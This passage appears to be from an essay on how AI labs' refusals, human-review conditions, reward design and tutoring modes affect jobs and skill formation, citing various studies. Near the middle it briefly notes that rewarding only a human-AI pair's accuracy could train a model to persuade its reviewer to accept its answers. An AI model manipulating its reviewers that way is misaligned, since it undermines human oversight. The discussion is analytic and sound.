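Even if labs jointly refused to allow a use, they could delay it by at most about four months on average, and only for work that requires the newest models. Open-weight models can probably now do anything that a leading model could do more than four months ago. Klarna's assistant was already answering customers in early 2024, so a refusal now would hardly slow the replacement of customer service workers.

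Faisal reported that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If the four-month lag also applies to task length, the best closed models can finish tasks about 2^(4 ÷ 3.6), or 2.2, times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed models can finish 40-hour tasks, open-weight models can finish tasks of about 18 hours. As a rough estimate, a refusal would then delay only tasks of between 18 and 40 hours, by about four months.

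The delay could be longer for some customers, because an open-weight model may do worse in a real job than on the tests behind the estimate. A community bank would also have to find engineers or a hosting company to run the model, and might have to go without the support and guarantees a large supplier offers. Labs have some control over the delay, because some open-weight developers may train their models on the output of closed ones. If the bans on this worked better, a lab's refusal would delay customers for longer.

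The value of a four-month delay depends on what people do with the time. When OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities, software companies can use the delay to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. Four months would not be enough for a support worker to train as an electrician. A short delay might help workers who are about to retire or already changing jobs, but other workers would need more time than a lab's refusal could give them.

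### When a human reviewer does real work

The conditions on high-risk uses might keep some people employed, since someone has to review the cases. The number depends on how long each review takes. Suppose ten people each spend two hours per case, an AI could decide 90% of the cases correctly, and reviewers redo any case in which they spot an error.

| Review time per case | Errors the reviewers catch | People needed (before = 10) | Wrong decisions per 100 cases |
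|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | All | 8.5 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | All | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | Half | 1.3 | 5 |
| 1 minute | None | 0.1 | 10 |

In the last row, the reviewer only signs the decisions. Work that took ten people now takes one of them about 40 minutes a day, and one decision in ten is wrong. Even a careful half-hour review removes almost two-thirds of the work. So the condition can protect the people the decisions affect without saving many of the jobs of the people who used to make them.

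Anthropic narrows the condition further by letting customers skip the review when they pay an insurance claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered, provided that the decision is wholly favourable. If an insurer pays 80 of every 100 claims in full, people need to review only the other 20. This is sensible for claimants, and it makes approving a claim slightly cheaper than refusing one, but it leaves even less work for claims handlers. Anthropic also exempts internal drafting, research and summaries, which are the tasks that a law firm gives to its first-year associates. The firm still needs a partner to review its advice, but the policy does not require it to employ associates.

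A review is more likely to be meaningful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A doctor who has just examined the patient can notice that a recommended drug makes no sense. A recruiter who sees only the model's ranking of 400 applicants can do little except approve it, and spending five minutes on each application would take more than 33 hours. The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree without missing a target. Even that may not be enough, since the radiologists who used CheXpert had the training and authority that Anthropic requires and still often overruled the tool at the wrong times.

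Anthropic asks for a "meaningful" review but sets no minimum time and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. Its rule for physical equipment requires that a qualified person be able to watch a machine and stop it at any time, but does not limit how many machines one person may watch. On the API, Anthropic sees the recommendation its model produces but not what the reviewer does with it.

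A customer could measure this for itself. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they check. An insurer could similarly slip wrong recommendations into a handler's queue at random, keep them from reaching claimants, and count how many the handler catches. A lab could require large customers in high-risk areas to run such tests and report the results. A handler who missed most of the planted errors would be approving recommendations without really reviewing them, and the insurer would have to allow more time per case or stop claiming that a person checks them.

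## What training and interface design can direct

The design of an AI tool affects how many of its mistakes a reviewer catches. The model can flag the step it is unsure about or state a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, and the interface can show the evidence for an answer or only the answer. A lab trains the model and designs its own products, so it has some control over both. Software firms that build on the lab's API design their own interfaces, but the model's behavior still reflects the lab's training.

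### Rewarding the model or the pair

Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check teaches a model to finish those tasks. The model gets no reward for asking the user a good question or leaving a decision to them unless doing so also raises its success rate. A lab could instead reward the model for what a person achieves with its help.

The two kinds of reward can favour different improvements. Suppose an AI assesses an insurance claim correctly with probability *p*, and a claims handler working alone does so with probability *q*. The handler checks each of the AI's answers, catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the right ones, and redoes every claim she rejects. Together they get a claim right with probability

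*p* − *p* × *f* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *q*.

The subtracted term covers right answers she replaces with wrong ones, and the added term covers errors she catches and fixes. In the table, *q* is 60%.

| | AI alone is right | Errors she catches | Right answers she rejects | Handler and AI together are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 30% | 30% | 67% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 30% | 30% | 74% |
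| Same model, clearer about its doubts | 70% | 60% | 10% | 78% |
| Much stronger model | 95% | 30% | 30% | 85% |
| Much stronger model, clearer about its doubts | 95% | 60% | 10% | 93% |

A lab that rewards the model's success working alone makes the model stronger, which adds seven points in this example. A lab that rewards the success of the model and handler together might do better by training the model to show which claims it is unsure about, which adds eleven points. The example slightly overstates how well the pair does, because it assumes that the claims the model finds hard are no harder than usual for the handler.

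Once the AI is right 95% of the time, even the careful handler lowers accuracy. If she catches 60% of its errors, she has to reject fewer than 5% of its right answers to improve accuracy. At that point, a lab that rewarded only the pair's accuracy would be training the model to persuade her to accept its answers. This kind of reward therefore keeps a person involved only while they improve the result.

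### Testing people and AI together

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatoq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When the person was stronger than the AI, the pair beat both, but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI. Working together tended to hurt performance on decisions, such as spotting a fake review, and improve it on creating things, such as text. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used a chatbot like today's, and their average is a poor guide to current models.

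*CentaurEval (2025)* is a coding benchmark that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, on problems designed to show what collaboration adds. Of the top 15 participants, 12 reported relying on the AI for high-level help, and the researchers found in the logs that they reasoned with it towards better approaches. So in late 2025, people could still do more than approve the AI's work on some programming problems. The researchers designed the problems for this purpose, so the benchmark doesn't measure how common such problems are in a programmer's working day.

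In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for many more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. They argue that tests influence what researchers work on, so testing people and AI together would turn developers towards augmentation. Researchers could also measure directly whether a model is helpful or easy to understand, which is difficult when nobody is using it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). They think today's focus on autonomous, superhuman performance carries an implicit goal of replacing people.

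Kulveit and colleagues admit that testing human-AI pairs is difficult, but they think the problems are no worse than others the field has solved. Progress has been slow, though. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt and Brynjolfsson work, still describes its centaur evaluations as "being prepared".

Even a good centaur evaluation might not favour augmentation. If the AI is much stronger than the person, the pair scores best when the person approves everything the AI does, so a lab could move up the ranking by building a better automator. Publishing the AI's solo score next to the pair's would show whether the person had added anything.

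### Training a model to work with someone

Two research groups have tried to train models for collaboration. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues, addresses the problem that users often leave out important details at the start of a conversation. A model rewarded for each reply separately tends to guess at them and write a complete answer. Wu and colleagues use a simulated user to play out how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, and reward the reply according to how well those conversations end. The model learns to ask questions that will save corrections later. When 201 people tried it, they were more satisfied than with the standard model and spent about 10% less time.

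Using a simulated user makes this affordable, since hiring people for millions of practice conversations would cost too much. But a simulated user doesn't get tired or learn from the work. The reward also depends on the finished document, so it doesn't encourage the model to help the user learn to write the next one alone.

Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues come closer to rewarding the user's control in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They define empowerment as how much a person's choices can affect what happens next. Their coding assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the next step is hard to predict, on the theory that the programmer has a real decision to make there. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time. The study was small, and the method has a long-run weakness, because the assistant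 will find fewer places to stop as models get better at predicting what a programmer would choose.

### What the labs' rules for their models say about dependence

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but Claude should act differently if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. Anthropic also accepts that people can depend on a good source in a healthy way, as they do on a trusted doctor or an encyclopaedia, provided their trust reflects how reliable the source is.

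OpenAI's Model Spec deals mainly with emotional reliance. Since October 2025, the Spec has included guidance for models to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Anthropic's standard is sensible but hard to apply at work. A junior engineer with a deadline might ask Claude for code that uses an unfamiliar library. She hasn't asked to learn anything, and Claude can't tell whether she will have to repair that code next year, when she would need to understand it. Giving her the code follows the most natural reading of the constitution.

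Both labs also focus here on the person using the model. A support worker whose customers now talk to the model isn't its user, so rules about dependence don't help her keep her job.

### One model as a chatbot and as a tutor

The clearest evidence that design matters comes from a school trial. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Teachers reviewed a topic with the whole class, and each class then practised in one of three randomly assigned ways. According to The Hechinger Report, the students had four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic.

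Some classes used a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Others used the same model with instructions, written with teachers' input, to give students hints instead of the answer. The remaining classes had their usual books and notes. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI.

| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Test without AI, compared with students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
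| Tutor version | 127% better | About the same |

Judged on joint performance during practice, the tutor would have ranked first, the plain chatbot second and no AI last. But people learned least with the plain chatbot, and only as much with the tutor as with ordinary study. Centaur evaluations would also miss this unless they tested what the person could do alone afterwards.

The Hechinger Report says that students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. PsyPost reports that some had copied down wrong answers without understanding them.

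It is hard to say which feature of the tutor prevented the harm, because it gave hints but also had the teachers' input, which may have reduced its mistakes. Any deployer could make this sort of change without a lab's help. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that the researchers only added instructions and safeguards to an existing model.

Fan reviews two other trials that randomly assigned the kind of help people received. In one, 329 students got either direct feedback or only prompts to reflect, and those who got feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts. In the other, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. A design that makes people do more of the thinking can therefore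 fail if it gives them too little to work with. One way to avoid this is to have the person do the task and the AI critique it.

Studies that gave people access to AI and let them choose how to use it have had conflicting results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that AI improved students' scores on tests they took without it. A single study session raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that, with a smaller gain remaining a week later. But Fan reports that in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help made people worse at working alone afterwards, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

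### Learning to code with an assistant

Anthropic tested a similar question on working programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

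The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers with AI into six groups.

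| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by handing over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
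| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The engineers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Learning may not take so little extra time in general. The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the groups.

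*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment with programming students. Students without AI took 11.4 minutes on one task, compared with 5.9 for students with it. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with AI. At a later check, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line of code is a modest skill, but someone who can't remember any of it will probably struggle to explain the program to a colleague.

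These experiments last about an hour and involve people learning something new. A senior engineer who asks an agent for a routine script may lose no skill worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin also gave their quiz minutes after the work, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up after more practice.

The labs already offer a possible remedy in modes meant to build understanding, such as Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode. Shen and Tamkin did not test these modes. The nearest test of a lab's teaching tools is a small trial with 165 secondary-school students, which Google DeepMind and the British tutoring company Eedi reported in November 2025. It used LearnLM, a model Google trained for teaching. Human tutors checked each message LearnLM drafted and approved about three quarters of them with little or no change. Students who received this help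 solved 66% of the problems that opened the next topic, compared with 61% for students taught by human tutors alone. LearnLM's training seems to have helped, but tutors were supervising it, and a student at home would have no such check.

### The couriers' phone calls

Frontier labs contributed little to one of the best-measured cases of AI helping workers. China's two main food-delivery platforms use millions of couriers, some of whom are deaf or hard of hearing. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the platforms before and after it introduced a calling tool for these couriers. Two of the researchers described the work to the Hoover Institution (2026) in June.

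Yanyou Chen spent a couple of days working alongside the couriers and saw few problems at restaurants, where staff know the routine. The problems came at customers' buildings, where a courier may need to phone for a door code or ask someone to come down. Deaf couriers couldn't make the call, so they delivered later and got more bad ratings, each of which brought a fine. They earned about 10% less per hour than other couriers.

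The courier picks a ready-made message or types one, and the tool phones the customer and reads it aloud in a natural-sounding AI voice. The researchers compared deaf couriers with others before and after the launch, and they estimate that the tool closed about three quarters of the gap in final-stage speed, two thirds of the gap in bad ratings, and a third of the gap in hourly pay. The benefits went mostly to couriers with profound hearing loss, who make up about half of the deaf couriers.

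Some of these figures may change, because the National Bureau of Economic Research has taken down its copy of the study until the researchers update it. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* (Jamison, 2026) described the pay gap as shrinking from 8% to 3%. One of the study's researchers had done paid work for the platform on another subject. The direction of the result seems fairly secure, because the gains are concentrated where one would expect, at the customer's door and among the people who can hear least.

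The tool automates one task, a phone call, which makes the rest of the courier's work more valuable, so Acemoglu and colleagues count it as pro-worker. They date it to 2024, but the researchers put its launch in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. The platform built it because deaf couriers were already profitable, since they worked longer hours and were much less likely to quit. The tool made them more profitable still, and the rival platform soon introduced its own version.

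A lab could hardly have designed this, because it would have had to know that couriers get stuck at apartment gates, that bad ratings cost them money, and that there were enough deaf couriers to justify the effort. Mitchell Hoffman, another of the researchers, told the Hoover Institution that a tool for a rarer disability might not be worthwhile for a company, and that governments might have more reason to intervene in such cases. A lab can, however, make voices that customers don't mind hearing. China Daily (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan added speech-to-text and AI calling to its app for couriers in December 2024, but a deaf driver for a ride-hailing service told the newspaper that some passengers still hang up as soon as they hear the AI.

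### Whether people keep the slower design

Deaf couriers have no reason to give up the calling tool, because it is the fastest way for them to do the job, but students can leave a tutor that withholds answers for a chatbot that supplies them. Students in the Turkish trial used the version their class was given, but at home they could switch to another chatbot. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that students tend to use ordinary AI tools "as an answer machine". Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations, in almost half of which students asked for a result and received it with little engagement.

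The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial could get the full solution from the AI with one request, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. Of the 24 engineers the researchers classified, 12 stayed engaged and 12 relied on the AI to do the work. Four of those who relied on it had started by asking questions but shifted to delegating within 35 minutes. Many people, then, will keep thinking when they don't have to. However, these engineers knew a quiz was coming, and most people at work don't expect one.

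People also get poor feedback on the skills they are losing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles, with optional AI help at first and then alone. Their scores with AI overstated how well they would do without it. Once they were working alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Someone who judges by immediate results will see no reason to switch to a slower mode.

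People may be more likely to use AI as a coach if they expect to be tested without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of relying on AI in practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who also appeared on the rosters of two major contests that require qualification. These users may simply be more talented, but they also have a strong reason to use AI as a coach, since they must eventually perform without it. Few office workers have the same reason.

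A lab still has some influence over how people use AI through its defaults, as Cursor's switch to an agent by default suggested. OpenAI could open Study Mode automatically when a request looks like homework, and Anthropic could do the same with Learning mode when an engineer starts using an unfamiliar library. Either change would annoy people who only wanted the answer, and some of them would leave for a rival.

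A school or an employer can go further, because it can remove the faster option. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, includes an example in which a developer has set the model up as a maths tutor and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model is supposed to keep tutoring. An employer could use the same arrangement for its trainees if it was willing to accept slower work now in return for staff who could later find the AI's mistakes.
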